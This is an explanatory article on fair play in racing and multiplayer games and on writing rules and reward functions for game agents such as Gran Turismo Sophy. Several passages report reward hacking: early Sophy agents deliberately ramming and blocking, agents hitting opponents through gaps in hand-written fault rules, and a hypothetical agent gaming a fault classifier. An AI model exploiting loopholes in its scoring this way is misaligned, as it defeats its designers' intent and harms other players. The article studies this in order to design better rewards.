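# Judging sportsmanship and etiquette in racing and multiplayer game agents

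## What counts as fair play in a game, and who decides

Sportsmanship and etiquette are standards of conduct that players expect of one another beyond the rules of a game. They have become a practical concern in artificial intelligence because software agents now race, fight and build alongside people in video games. A racing agent can be faster than any human and still be unpleasant to race against. Fair play is harder to measure than speed because much of it is unwritten, and the written rules leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them.

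People confuse several kinds of conduct when they discuss fair play. Cheating means breaking the rules of the game to gain an advantage, usually in secret, as when a footballer handles the ball while the referee is looking elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) raises a case that this everyday definition doesn't handle well, in which a player breaks a rule only to cancel out an advantage that a refereeing error gave the other side. Written conduct rules govern how competitors treat each other. Formula 1's rules, as reproduced by Sky Sports, ban driving "unnecessarily slowly, erratically" or in a way that might endanger others. A driver who crawls around a blind corner breaks that rule even if he gains nothing by it.

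Etiquette is the set of unwritten or loosely written rules of conduct that players of a game expect one another to follow. In football, for example, players kick the ball out of play when someone needs medical attention. No rule requires this, but both teams will criticize a player who carries on towards goal instead. Playing hard does not in itself break these standards. A racing driver may cover the inside of a corner to force a rival to take the longer way round, because making things difficult for an opponent is part of racing.

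Sportsmanship is competing hard while respecting opponents and the etiquette of the game. The philosopher Diana Abad, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, counts the will to win as one of its four elements, along with fairness, equity and good form, and accepts that these can conflict. In multiplayer games, the opposite vice is griefing, which means spoiling other players' game or property in ways their community does not accept as play, such as knocking down a house that somebody spent a week building.

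### What an unwritten rule is

Formalism holds that a game is its written rules. Strict formalists conclude that a player who breaks a rule has stopped playing the game, which would mean that a false start permanently ends a sprint. Fred D'Agostino proposed a better account in 1981, in which every game has an "ethos", a set of "unofficial, implicit conventions" that determine how its rules apply in concrete circumstances. Friends playing football in a park often ignore the offside rule, while World Cup finalists follow it, and both groups are playing football.

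In racing, too, the ethos determines how much contact is acceptable. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) note in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that a small amount of unintentional contact between cars is common and accepted in the racing world, although the rules list various conditions under which a driver may earn a penalty. A newcomer who had memorised the rulebook would not know how much contact counts as a small amount.

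D'Agostino's account explains what unwritten rules do but gives no test for whether a particular one exists. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, supplies one. Take a rule of behaviour R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P meets two conditions:

1. They know that R exists and that it applies in S.
2. They prefer to follow R in S, provided they believe that enough others follow it (empirical expectations) and that enough others expect them to follow it (normative expectations). Some people also need to believe that those others want them to comply and may punish or reward them.

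The preference is conditional, so a norm can exist in a group that is not following it. People follow it once enough of them believe the conditions hold.

Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for "mixed-motive" situations, in which interests conflict but everyone could gain from restraint. The textbook example is the prisoner's dilemma, which can also describe two drivers entering a corner side by side. Each can leave the other room or squeeze. If both leave room, each gets a payoff of 3. If both squeeze, each gets 1. If only one squeezes, the squeezer gets 4 and the other gets 0. A driver who cares only about these payoffs always squeezes, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. A driver who follows a norm of leaving room most prefers that both leave room, then that both squeeze, then squeezing someone who left room, and lastly being squeezed after leaving room. That driver leaves room when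 expecting the same in return, and squeezes otherwise. The norm turns the conflict into a problem of matching what others do, so it can collapse once players stop expecting each other to follow it.

A norm belongs to a population, so the same rule can bind one group of players and not another. Observers also rarely see the acts that a norm forbids. Someone who watches a hundred clean races cannot tell from the footage whether the drivers avoid ramming because they think it wrong or because it would damage their own cars. Bicchieri concludes that one has to find out what people believe and expect, as well as what they do.

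Bicchieri classes "rules of etiquette" as conventions, like traffic signals, which require no sacrifice to follow once everybody else does. Typing "gg" (good game) at the end of an online match is etiquette of that sort. But racers also use "etiquette" for rules of restraint that lose them time or places, and those rules are social norms in Bicchieri's strict sense.

### Three hard cases

Late in the 2024 Australian Grand Prix, George Russell was closing on Fernando Alonso when he crashed. Telemetry showed that Alonso had lifted off the throttle about 100 metres earlier than on any previous lap, touched the brakes, sped up and braked again, RaceFans reported. The two cars never touched, as Formula 1's *EXPLAINED* pointed out, but the stewards still penalised Alonso. They could not determine whether he wanted a better exit from the corner or wanted to cause Russell problems, but they ruled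 that the driving was at least "potentially dangerous" either way. The guidelines set a baseline penalty of ten seconds for this offence. The stewards gave Alonso 20 because they considered his deliberate choice of an unusual manoeuvre an aggravating circumstance, unlike a simple mistake, according to the ruling that RaceFans printed.

Wurman and colleagues describe an ordinary misjudgement, in which a human brakes for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than their agent would. If the agent behind doesn't allow for this, it hits the human's car and gets the penalty. Early braking can put the blame on either car, depending on whether the driver ahead deliberately upset an expectation that the driver behind was relying on. Somebody who brakes early in order to be hit exploits both that reliance and the habit of blaming whoever did the hitting. This breaches etiquette by any standard,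 and in Formula 1 it also breaks a written rule, though proving the intention may be impossible.

A deliberate foul can benefit a team despite the penalty. In the sprint race at Miami in 2024, Kevin Magnussen held up the cars behind him while his Haas team-mate Nico Hülkenberg drove away in seventh place. Magnussen repeatedly left the track and collected 35 seconds of time penalties, according to RacingNews365's *Magnussen escapes stewards' wrath but FIA face call for change*. He finished near the back, but Hülkenberg kept seventh, and Autosport credited the defence with securing two points for the team. Magnussen said the penalties were well deserved and, in The Straits Times, called the tactics "stupid".

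Under the distinction Black (2026) draws in *When a Foul is Not a Foul*, this was a strategic foul, not cheating. Cheating depends on concealment, whereas a strategic foul still works after the referee has seen and punished it, because the player has already factored in the penalty. Black quotes the philosopher J. S. Russell, who compares such fouls to paying a toll to cross a bridge. They fit D'Agostino's category of acts that are impermissible, because they break a rule, but acceptable to the people playing.

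Imbrišević, in *Robert Simon and the Morality of Strategic Fouling*, finds that category implausible. A penalty is meant to restore the balance that the foul upset, but the strategic fouler still has an advantage after the penalty, and did not gain it by outplaying anybody. Robert Simon had defended such fouls at the end of close basketball games, arguing that they make evenly matched teams prove themselves at free throws as well. Imbrišević replies that one side has no authority to change what the contest tests. As an example of a remedy, he cites the rule American professional basketball adopted in 2016, which lets the fouled team keep the ball.

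The Miami stewards ended up close to both positions. They investigated Magnussen for unsportsmanlike behaviour and disagreed with the way he had driven, but decided that it fell short of that charge. They also said that penalties for repeat infringements might have to rise, as PlanetF1's *Kevin Magnussen escapes punishment after FIA investigation into alleged unsportsmanlike racing* reported. Imbrišević seems right about the remedy. The ruling does not settle whether the tactic was also bad form, which depends on what other drivers expect of a team-mate in that position.

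Many multiplayer games run on separate servers, each hosting a copy of the game world with its own community. Killing another player is the purpose of a server set up for combat, but on a server where a group is building a town together, it spoils the game for the others, who will call it griefing. The software permits the act in both places, so the game's code alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Bicchieri's definition does, because "Do not kill other players" has many conditional followers on the building server and hardly any on the combat server.

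Combat servers have etiquette too. Killing newcomers the instant they appear, before they can move, annoys many players who otherwise accept being shot at. Taylor (2009), in *Gaming Ethics, Rules, Etiquette, and Learning*, makes the general point that computer games have unwritten rules as well as formal ones, and that descriptions of games too often leave out the unwritten ones.

### Who judges

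In racing, officials called stewards review incidents and decide who, if anyone, to penalise. In the Gran Turismo races that Wurman and colleagues describe, stewards rule straight away, and the game then forces a penalised car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track. The rules are ambiguous, and stewards weigh a lot of context, including how contact affected the immediate prospects of the cars involved. Competent stewards can disagree, which matters when researchers use their rulings as evidence about an agent.

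Sometimes a judge has to go beyond the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an 1887 baseball game in which a Louisville player, Reddy Mack, crossed home plate and then got in the Brooklyn catcher's way so that a teammate could score. The rules prohibited only base runners from interfering with fielders, and Mack was no longer a base runner. The umpire called the teammate out anyway, and the rules were later changed. Philosophers called broad internalists think the umpire was appealing to the purpose of baseball, which is to test running, batting, throwing and catching, not wrestling.

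Their argument fills a gap in D'Agostino's account. Players' acceptance alone does not make a practice fair, because a group can have a vile ethos, such as the encyclopedia's example of a convention of spitting at opponents.

Most online games run without a live official. Players report one another through a menu, and moderators, who work for a company or are appointed by a server's owner, review chat logs and recordings and then warn, suspend or ban players. Much enforcement happens without moderators. Bicchieri lists the informal sanctions that follow a broken norm, from gossip to open censure and ostracism, and these are familiar to players on small servers.

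### How a game agent learns, and Gran Turismo Sophy

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score, and adjusts so that actions leading to higher scores become more likely. It learns a policy, a function that maps its observations to actions. For a racing agent, the observations might be the shape of the track ahead and the positions of nearby cars, and the actions are steering, throttle and brake.

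The score comes from a reward function, a formula that the designers write and that the agent learns to maximise over time. Magnussen's bargain is built into this method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent earns 8 points for gaining a place and loses 5 for hitting another car. Hitting a car to gain a place then earns a net 3 points, and an agent that explores enough will discover this. Designers can make the penalty very large, but it always just subtracts from the score and cannot express disapproval.

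In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. The method has produced very strong players of board games, but it teaches etiquette poorly because the copies share the agent's habits. An agent that has raced only against copies that brake as precisely as it does is badly prepared for a person who brakes a little early. Imitation learning instead trains an agent to reproduce recorded human play. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, predicts the human's next action.

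Gran Turismo Sophy is a racing agent that Sony AI and Polyphony Digital built for Polyphony's PlayStation driving game Gran Turismo. In 2021, four copies of Sophy twice raced a team of four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers. The humans won 86 to 70 on 2 July, and Sophy won 104 to 52 on 21 October. Sophy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward function that penalized collisions. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), it trained from experience and not from human demonstrations, so whatever etiquette it has did not come from copying people. It has been a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7 since November 2023, and version 3.0 came out in December 2025.

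An agent's conduct can lag far behind its skill, as Sophy's did. Wurman and colleagues report that within a day or two of training, it could lap faster than 95% of the human players in the team's reference data. But according to Sony AI, a week before the July event it was crashing into opponents on purpose and blocking aggressively, and Polyphony Digital's testers warned that this would get it disqualified. The team redesigned parts of the reward and trained new agents within the week.

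Alonso was penalized without touching anyone, and racers accept some light contact, so avoiding contact is neither sufficient nor necessary for good conduct. An agent that brakes whenever a rival comes near would have a spotless collision record but would fail at the half of sportsmanship that involves competing.

Driving like a human is no better as a definition of fair play. Igor Fraga, one of three champions who tried to beat Sophy's lap times, said that it carried more speed into corners than human drivers did and found lines they had never realised were possible, but driving an unfamiliar line is not unsporting. Human drivers don't always show restraint, either. In the last race of the October rematch, the stewards gave Sophy two penalties for excessive contact and gave the human champions one penalty and two warnings.

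## Turning an unwritten rule into a test

Most racing drivers would recognise the norm "do not weave to block". A driver defending a position may move across once to cover a rival's way past, but may not keep swerving in front of that rival. A steward can apply this to a replay without defining anything, but an automated test must specify how far a car has to move sideways for it to count as a move, how close the car behind has to be, and when the count resets.

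### What motorsport has written down

The FIA (2026), the world governing body of motorsport, issued its current Driving Standards Guidelines for Formula 1 in February. Drivers had asked for guidelines in 2022 so they would know how stewards would interpret the rules. The FIA (2025) now reviews them with the drivers every year, so the people who hold the norm have a say in its wording.

Much of the text concerns the relative positions of two cars. A driver overtaking on the inside of a corner is entitled to room if their front axle is at least level with the other car's mirror before and at the apex, the innermost point of the line through the corner. On the outside, the overtaking car's front axle has to be ahead of the other car's at the apex. Once the overtaking driver has earned priority, the defender must avoid hitting that car or forcing it off the track. A program with access to both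 cars' positions could check these conditions.

The FIA's other conditions would be harder to test. The inside overtaker must also be under control, must not have "dived in", and must have taken a reasonable line "in the Stewards' estimation". The FIA adds that the apex can vary with the line and the corner, so even the moment of measurement is open to argument. The document, headed "GUIDELINES and NOT REGULATIONS" on its first page, also lists ten questions about how the cars got into the incident, including "What could the drivers reasonably see, know, or anticipate?"

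The passage most relevant to weaving applies to straights: "More than one change of direction to defend a position is not permitted." A driver who has defended away from the racing line (the fastest path, which usually enters a corner from the outer edge of the track) may move back towards it, but should leave at least one car width between the car and the edge of the track. Once braking begins, the defender may not change direction except to follow the racing line.

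The FIA may also make an exception for a move to break the slipstream, the pocket of low air resistance behind a car, if the following car is a safe distance behind. Green Hell Racing's *General rules and driver conduct*, the rulebook of an amateur sim-racing league, treats continuous weaving to prevent slipstreaming as blocking. A test written for one group of drivers can therefore give the wrong answer for another.

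The FIA's *Olympic Virtual Series* (2021) regulations, for an event held in Gran Turismo Sport, are inconsistent about blocking. They ban more than one change of direction in defence, but their list of punishable incidents includes "Blocking with more than 2 direction changes on the track". A driver who changes direction exactly twice therefore breaks the rule but isn't covered by the list. Perhaps whoever wrote the list counted moving across and back as two changes. Stewards can tolerate that ambiguity, but a programmer has to pick a number. The regulations are more precise about when two cars are side by side, requiring at least a third of the car behind to be alongside the car in front.

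The game's current championship, the Gran Turismo World Series, has looser rules. Its viewer's guide (Gran Turismo, 2026) lists "persistently blocking another driver" as unsportsmanlike conduct that brings an instant penalty, but also describes drivers who build a gap early and then "skilfully block their rivals" to win. Some blocking is evidently allowed, but the guide doesn't define the limit. The series overview (Gran Turismo, 2026) ends its list of forbidden actions with "Any unsportsmanlike conduct", and PlayStation's *Terms and Conditions* allow the promoter to disqualify an entrant for unsporting behaviour at its sole discretion.

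Gran Turismo 7 already enforces some rules automatically. Its manual lists custom-race penalties for taking shortcuts, hitting walls, hitting other cars and cutting across the pit-lane line. It also lists a setting that enforces flags, but none for blocking.

### Blocking as a formula

*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) defines two rules of sportsmanship precisely enough for a program to check. Its simulated race has two cars, a defender D in front and an attacker A behind. For each car, d is the distance travelled along the track, e is the sideways distance from the centreline, and v is the speed. W is the width of a car, 1.8 m.

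Both rules use a function called Block, which equals 1 when the defender is ahead and the cars overlap sideways, and 0 otherwise:

Block = 1 if d_D > d_A and |e_D − e_A| ≤ W

The one-motion rule is meant to stop the defender from blocking twice. The defender violates it if there are four moments t1 < t2 < t3 < t4 at which the attacker's way past is open, closed, open and closed again:

Block(t1) = 0, Block(t2) = 1, Block(t3) = 0, Block(t4) = 1

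The enough-space rule protects an attacker who is trying to pass along the edge of the track. The defender violates it if the way past is open at t1, the attacker is then more than 1.5 m/s faster and within a car width of the edge, and the way is closed at some later moment t2. With T for the width of the track, 5.8 m:

Block(t1) = 0, v_A(t1) − v_D(t1) > 1.5, T/2 − |e_A(t1)| ≤ W, Block(t2) = 1

On this track, an attacker counts as near the edge once the centre of the car is at least 1.1 m from the centreline.

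A program plans six seconds ahead for both cars, neither of which learns. The cars take turns choosing an intended position, 1 m to the left or right of the centreline, for three rounds. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search to sample many sequences of choices, then works out the collision-free paths the cars would drive. Huang and colleagues left the rules out of this calculation and used them to score the finished paths, because a rule that is either broken or unbroken gives an optimiser no gradient to follow.

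The score is called a utility. The defender's is

u_D = 1.1 × (defender's progress) − (attacker's progress) − 15 × SPS

where progress is distance along the track and SPS is 1 if the defender broke the rule and 0 if not. A violation therefore costs the defender 15 points, however many times it weaves.

A rough calculation shows why that is enough. In the runs that Huang and colleagues illustrate, the attacker can drive at 12 m/s and the defender at 10 m/s. If the defender keeps the attacker behind for six seconds, both cover about 60 m and the defender scores 66 − 60 = 6. If the attacker gets past without delay, it covers 72 m and the defender scores 66 − 72 = −6. Holding the attacker back with an illegal second block scores 6 − 15 = −9, so the defender scores higher by giving way.

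Over ten seconds, the same arithmetic favours the foul. Giving way scores 110 − 120 = −10, while blocking illegally scores 110 − 100 − 15 = −5. The penalty deters the defender only when blocking would gain less than 15 m, which at these speeds means for less than seven and a half seconds. Magnussen made the same kind of choice at Miami, and trained agents also learn to commit fouls that gain them more than the penalty takes away. Human stewards can adjust the penalty. The FIA's *2025 Formula 1 Penalty and Point Guidelines* (2025) set a range for a second change of direction, from five seconds up to a drive-through, which is a slow trip through the pit lane.

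### What happened when the cars knew the rule

Huang and colleagues ran the race from 50 random starting states on a straight and 50 in a corner, with four combinations of which cars accounted for the rule. A defender accounts for the rule if its utility includes the penalty, and an attacker does if it plans as if the defender will incur that penalty. When only one car accounts for the rule, the program fixes the attacker's strategy and then lets the defender respond to it.

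These are the results on the straight. A negative lead means that the attacker finished behind.

| Who knows the rule | Attacker's average lead, one-motion rule | Defender's violation rate, one-motion rule | Attacker's average lead, enough-space rule | Defender's violation rate, enough-space rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.10 m | 0.04 | −2.10 m | 0.16 |
| Both | 4.27 m | 0 | 1.46 m | 0 |
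| Only the attacker | −2.10 m | 0.94 | −2.10 m | 0.36 |
| Only the defender | −2.10 m | 0 | −0.52 m | 0 |

The 0.04 in the first row is low mostly because the attacker gives up. It expects the defender to block as often as necessary, so it judges overtaking impossible and follows. One block is enough, and the defender rarely needs a second. When only the attacker knows the one-motion rule, it switches sides after the first block, expecting the defender to stay put. The defender isn't bound by the rule and blocks again, which raises the rate to 0.94. The defender would have weaved just as readily in the first case, so a test for weaving needs an opponent that seriously tries to get past.

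The zeros also need careful interpretation. When both cars know the one-motion rule, the attacker switches sides after the first block and the defender lets it through. When only the defender knows the rule, the attacker never tries the switch, and the defender keeps its lead without having to yield. An attacker can benefit from the enough-space rule by accident, though, just by staying near the edge, which is why its average deficit shrinks from 2.10 m to 0.52 m even when it doesn't know the rule. The corner produced the same pattern, with one-motion violation rates of 0.20 when neither car knew the rule and 0.88 when only the attacker did.

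A footnote to the results defines the violation rate as the percentage of frames in which the defender violates a rule. That is hard to reconcile with the formulas, which give one verdict for a whole run. Every reported rate is a multiple of 0.02, which would fit if Huang and colleagues had counted violations over 50 runs. So 0.94 probably means 47 of 50 runs, not 94% of frames. A per-frame rate would also depend on how long each violation lasted, so it can't be compared with a per-run rate.

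Huang and colleagues conclude that rules like these are necessary for fair racing, since without them the faster car could not pass. Their evidence comes from two cars racing for six seconds on a track only slightly wider than three cars. A defender can block a smaller share of a wider track. Gran Turismo's designers widened the game's fictional circuits to allow more head-to-head battles, which addresses the same problem without a conduct rule. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their search method works poorly with more players or longer sequences of choices.

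### A defender who never moved

A more basic fault is that the one-motion formula can blame the defender for the attacker's sideways movement. Suppose the defender stays ahead and drives straight down the middle of the track, at lateral position 0, while the attacker swings from side to side and is at 2.0, 0, 2.0 and 0 m at four successive moments. These are also the sideways distances between the cars. With a car width of 1.8 m, Block comes out as 0, 1, 0, 1, which the formula counts as weaving by the defender.

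The enough-space rule gives the same wrong result here if the attacker is more than 1.5 m/s faster. At 2.0 m, the attacker is at the edge of the track with room to pass, but it then steers in behind the defender and blocks its own path.

The opposite error, missing real weaving, is worse for anybody trying to catch it. Suppose the attacker moves between −1 and 1 m and the defender matches every move in step. The cars overlap the whole time, so Block is always 1. The formula counts a block only after the way past has been open, so it never finds a violation, even though the defender blocks every move.

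Both errors arise because the formula tracks the gap between the cars, which either driver can change. The norm is about what the defender does. A repaired rule can count defensive moves instead. Let a sideways movement by the defender start at time s and end at time t, when the defender stops or reverses direction. It counts as a defensive move if it covers at least half a metre, ends with the defender in the attacker's way, and leaves the defender closer to the attacker's line than staying put would have done:

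|e_D(t) − e_D(s)| ≥ 0.5, Block(t) = 1, |e_D(t) − e_A(t)| < |e_D(s) − e_A(t)|

A second such move on the same straight is a violation. The half-metre threshold is only an illustration, and drivers should help choose the real one. Under the repaired rule, the defender who drove straight is not in violation because he made no moves, while the one who copied the attacker is, because he made three.

The repaired rule still fails when a defender returns to the racing line. Suppose the racing line enters the next corner 2.0 m from the centreline, on the outer edge. The defender starts there and moves to −1 m to cover an attacker on the inside. The attacker switches to 1.5 m, and the defender moves back out to 0 m. The cars now overlap sideways by 0.3 m, so the repaired rule counts a second defensive move. But the track edge is 2.9 m from the centreline and the defender's car is 0.9 m wide on each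 side of its centre, which leaves 2.0 m between the car and the edge. The move is legal because that gap is more than the car width the FIA asks for.

The rule therefore needs an exception. A move back towards the racing line before braking doesn't count if it leaves at least one car width at the edge:

T/2 − |e_D(t)| − W/2 ≥ W

If the defender instead returns to 1.0 m, only 1.0 m of track remains and the exception does not apply. The exception also does not permit weaving, because a defender who returns legally and then moves to the inside again to cover the attacker has made a second defensive move. The enough-space formula also gives the wrong result for the legal return when the attacker is fast enough, because it tests for overlap and does not measure the space the defender left.

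| Case | Defender's positions (m) | Attacker's positions (m) | One-motion formula | Counting defensive moves | Counting moves, with the exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender drives straight | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 0, 2.0, 0 | Violation | Clear | Clear |
| Defender copies the attacker | −1, 1, −1, 1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | Clear | Violation | Violation |
| Defender returns and leaves room | 2.0, −1, −1, 0 | −1, −1, 1.5, 1.5 | Violation | Violation | Clear |
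| Defender returns and leaves too little room | 2.0, −1, −1, 1.0 | −1, −1, 1.5, 1.5 | Violation | Violation | Violation |

The last column is right in all four cases. The one-motion formula is right only in the fourth.

### Drafting a test

The same steps should work for other norms.

1. State the duty as something a player does or refrains from doing. "Do not make a second defensive move" is a duty. "The gap must not open and close twice" describes a situation that somebody else can bring about.

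2. Say who owes the duty. Here it is the driver in front, but the roles swap after every overtake, so the program has to give the new defender a fresh count. In a line of three cars, the middle driver is attacking one rival and defending against another.

3. Fix when the duty starts and ends. Block has no limit on distance, so a defender 200 m up the road can be "blocking". A usable rule might start when the attacker comes within a second of the defender, which would also need checking against what the FIA means by a safe distance. The allowance of one move should end where braking begins, because a stricter rule applies from there, and the count should restart on the next straight. Without a restart, a driver who covered the inside once on each of two straights would be guilty of weaving.

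4. List the exceptions, and for each one imagine a player trying to qualify for it on purpose. In August 2022, some Gran Turismo 7 players found that the penalty system forgave them for scraping along a wall if another car had just bumped them. They arranged to get bumped before a corner and then took it flat out against the wall, as OverTake reported. The operators set those players' points for the round to zero, according to Gran Turismo's *Sport Mode* (2022) notice. A test case with a deliberate bump might have exposed the problem before the race.

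5. Write cases on both sides of the line, and ask people who play the game to label them before anyone tunes the thresholds. The most useful cases come in pairs that differ in one respect, like the two returning defenders, who differ only in where they end up. Some cases should include an opponent who tempts the agent to break the rule. Run all of them again after every change, since fixing one error can easily cause another.

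Players will still disagree about some cases, and others will depend on context that only a human reviewer can weigh, such as a swerve to avoid debris. The drafters should decide in advance whether the program or the reviewer makes the final ruling on these cases. In 2024, Polyphony Digital cancelled leading drivers' points for a whole round over collisions, at least one of which the game's own system had not penalized. GTPlanet's *New Online Racing Penalties Leave Gran Turismo's Top Drivers Fuming* (2024) reported that one driver learned of the penalty 11 days after the race and that several top players called the penalties absurd.

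## Training a racing agent to avoid unfair collisions

A reward function has to score a collision as it happens, using only the data the game supplies, whereas Polyphony Digital could take 11 days to rule on a collision between human drivers. Sophy acts ten times a second, and the reward function compares the state of the race before and after each action. The game flags when two cars touch but, as Wurman and colleagues note, does not indicate whether the contact deserved a penalty. Sony AI's engineers tried several ways to approximate that judgment, and their agents were too timid and then too violent before they found one that was usable.

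### A penalty for every contact

The obvious approach is to subtract points whenever the agent touches another car. *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2021) did this with a forerunner of Sophy that learned to overtake cars driven by the game's built-in AI. The penalty grew with the square of the agent's own speed. Brushing a rival while both cars were doing 200 km/h therefore drew the same penalty as ramming a nearly stationary car at 200 km/h, though a steward would judge the two collisions very differently.

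Song and colleagues doubled the collision weight from 0.005 to 0.01 for the last part of one agent's training. They then compared the agent's fastest run past five cars with an expert human player's fastest run. The agent took less time but hit more cars and walls.

Sophy's early reward function penalised every collision, which made the agents too timid. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that in the first tests against some of the best players at Polyphony Digital, the agents sometimes braked while a rival was passing them, followed other cars too cautiously, or gave way as soon as somebody came close.

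Part of the cause was that the penalty also covered collisions that other drivers caused. The agent couldn't control those drivers, so it could only protect its score by keeping its distance. To show the effect, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over at the side of the track, waited for everyone to pass, and then drove round alone. The agent with milder penalties would also have been at a disadvantage in competition, because a human who noticed its habits could gain a position just by steering towards it.

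### Penalties based on fault

The team then tried to penalise the agent only for collisions it had caused. One idea was to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict which car, if any, was to blame for a collision. Sony AI didn't have enough labelled collisions to do this. Labelling them takes a lot of work because someone who understands racing has to watch each replay and weigh the context.

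More labels might not have solved the problem. Reinforcement learning favors whatever behavior scores well, and an agent that trains for thousands of hours will have some collisions in which the classifier wrongly labels it not at fault. It would then have an incentive to repeat them. A classifier that agreed with stewards on ordinary collisions between humans could still fail on the unusual ones that an agent learned to cause.

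Instead, the engineers wrote fault rules by hand, using the few labelled cases they had and conversations with esports stewards. They tried several versions, but with each one the agent found ways to hit an opponent without being penalized.

Sony AI has not published these rules, but a hypothetical example shows how one could fail. Suppose the reward function treats the car behind as at fault for any contact. An agent could draw slightly ahead of a rival in a corner and press against it until it runs off the track, and the rival would count as at fault. If the engineers added a rule about sideways movement, the agent could instead brake sharply in front of the next rival, which would be at fault for hitting it from behind.

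Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. A penalty based on fault does nothing to discourage unfair contacts that its rule fails to cover, whereas a penalty for every contact discourages even those that nobody anticipated.

According to Sony AI, this kind of loophole caused the ramming that testers warned would get Sophy disqualified from the July 2021 event. Sony AI says the warning came just over a week before the event, but the project lead, Peter Wurman, recalled it as two weeks in Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer sportsmanlike conduct*.

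### The reward function that raced

The main change in that last week was to combine a small penalty for any contact with larger penalties for clear offences. Wurman and colleagues give the formulas, shown here in simplified notation.

The any-collision penalty uses c_i, which is 1 when the agent is touching car i and 0 otherwise:

R_c = −max_i c_i

This penalty term is −1 whenever the agent is touching another car, regardless of who caused the contact or how many cars it is touching. It is meant to penalize every kind of contact.

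The rear-end penalty adds a_i, which is 1 when car i is ahead of the agent, and the two cars' velocities, v and v_i:

R_r = −Σ_i c_i × a_i × |v − v_i|²

Running into the back of a car is one of the most common ways to make its driver lose control and to get a penalty from the stewards. The penalty term grows with the square of the speed difference between the cars, so a hit at 6 m/s is penalized four times as heavily as one at 3 m/s. Two cars that brush at nearly equal speeds receive almost no penalty under this term, however fast they are both going. Song and colleagues' formula could not distinguish this kind of contact from a hit at a large speed difference.

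The unsporting-collision penalty uses u_i, which is 1 when the agent has an unsporting collision with car i:

R_uc = −max_i u_i

A collision counts as unsporting if the agent rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or if it collides with a car in a curve, unless an opponent caused the collision by rear-ending it. Wurman and colleagues used a separate penalty for unsporting collisions only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, where the cars exceed 300 km/h and the agent found collisions especially hard to avoid. Raising the penalty for all collisions there had made the agent very timid again.

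The passing bonus pulls the other way. Let L_i be the distance in metres by which car i is ahead of the agent, negative if it is behind, and L'_i the same distance one step later. The factor n_i is 1 if car i is between 20 m behind and 40 m ahead at either moment, and 0 otherwise:

R_ps = Σ_i (L_i − L'_i) × n_i

The passing bonus rewards an agent for gaining ground on a rival. Closing from 10 m behind to 9.5 m behind earns 0.5, and the agent keeps earning as it pulls away in front. It loses the same amount if the rival gains the same distance, because otherwise it could collect points forever by dropping back and passing the same car again. An agent with no passing bonus could stay behind a fast opponent and collect its reward for progress without risking a crash. When Wurman and colleagues removed the bonus in a later test, the average team score fell from 19.73 to 14.88, where 19.5 is a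 tie.

The engineers chose a weight for each term by hand, separately for each track. They added the weighted terms to others for progress, leaving the track, hitting walls and (except at Sarthe) sliding the tyres. The collision formulas are only a rough proxy for fault, as applying them to some familiar incidents shows.

| Incident | Any-collision penalty | Rear-end penalty | Unsporting penalty (Sarthe) |
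|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs into the back of a car on a straight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent brakes for no reason on a straight and the car behind hits it | Yes | No | No |
| Agent is slightly ahead on a straight and swerves into the car alongside | Yes | No | Yes |
| Car slightly ahead turns in on the agent in a curve | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent forces a rival off the track without touching it | No | No | No |

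The penalties in the second and fourth rows are the wrong way round. An agent that provokes a collision by braking gets only the small penalty, while an agent hit by a rival who carelessly turns in on it gets all three. At least the errors mostly make the agent too careful. Penalizing it too heavily for a rival's mistake makes it somewhat slower, which is better than giving it a lenient rule to exploit through its own misconduct.

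The last row matters more. None of the collision terms covers blocking without contact, although Polyphony Digital's testers had complained about blocking as well as ramming. The passing bonus even encourages blocking, since the agent avoids a loss by holding a rival back. Wurman and colleagues say they wanted defensive driving, and list blocking among the skills Sophy learned. Something else must have kept Sophy's blocking within acceptable limits, perhaps the collisions that reckless blocking tends to cause or the way the team chose among its trained agents.

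After the redesign, Sophy finished the July event with two collision infractions and a warning, while the humans had one infraction. Michael Spranger, then Sony AI's chief operating officer, told Digital Trends that Sophy lost because it had become too timid. For October, the team changed the training procedure, enlarged the neural network, adjusted some features and rewards, and improved the set of training opponents, so it's impossible to tell from the better October result how much the reward function contributed.

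### Taking the penalties away

Ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system and retrain it to see what changes, give a cleaner comparison. Wurman and colleagues trained some agents without the any-collision penalty and others with no collision penalties at all. They raced these agents in teams of four against four copies of the October Sophy at Sarthe. Each data point gives the team score and the number of "questionable collisions", a rough count of contacts that might have earned a penalty, averaged over ten seven-lap races.

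The agents became notably more aggressive as the team removed penalties, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. Agents trained without the any-collision penalty were still penalised for rear-ending opponents and for collisions that counted as unsporting under the Sarthe rule. Their reward function therefore resembled the earlier attempts to penalise only fault, and it failed in much the same way. The small penalty that applied regardless of fault curbed aggression that the more selective penalties could not.

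These races were all against an agent rather than people, and all took place at Sarthe, the track with the most incidents in the October event. The ablations are good evidence that this reward function needed its collision penalties, but they don't show that the same mixture would suit a slower track or a car that is easier to control.

### Why the agent stopped hiding

The final design brought back a penalty for every contact, which had earlier produced timid agents. Sony AI says the timidity did not return because the agent had become better at driving near other cars and had trained against better opponents.

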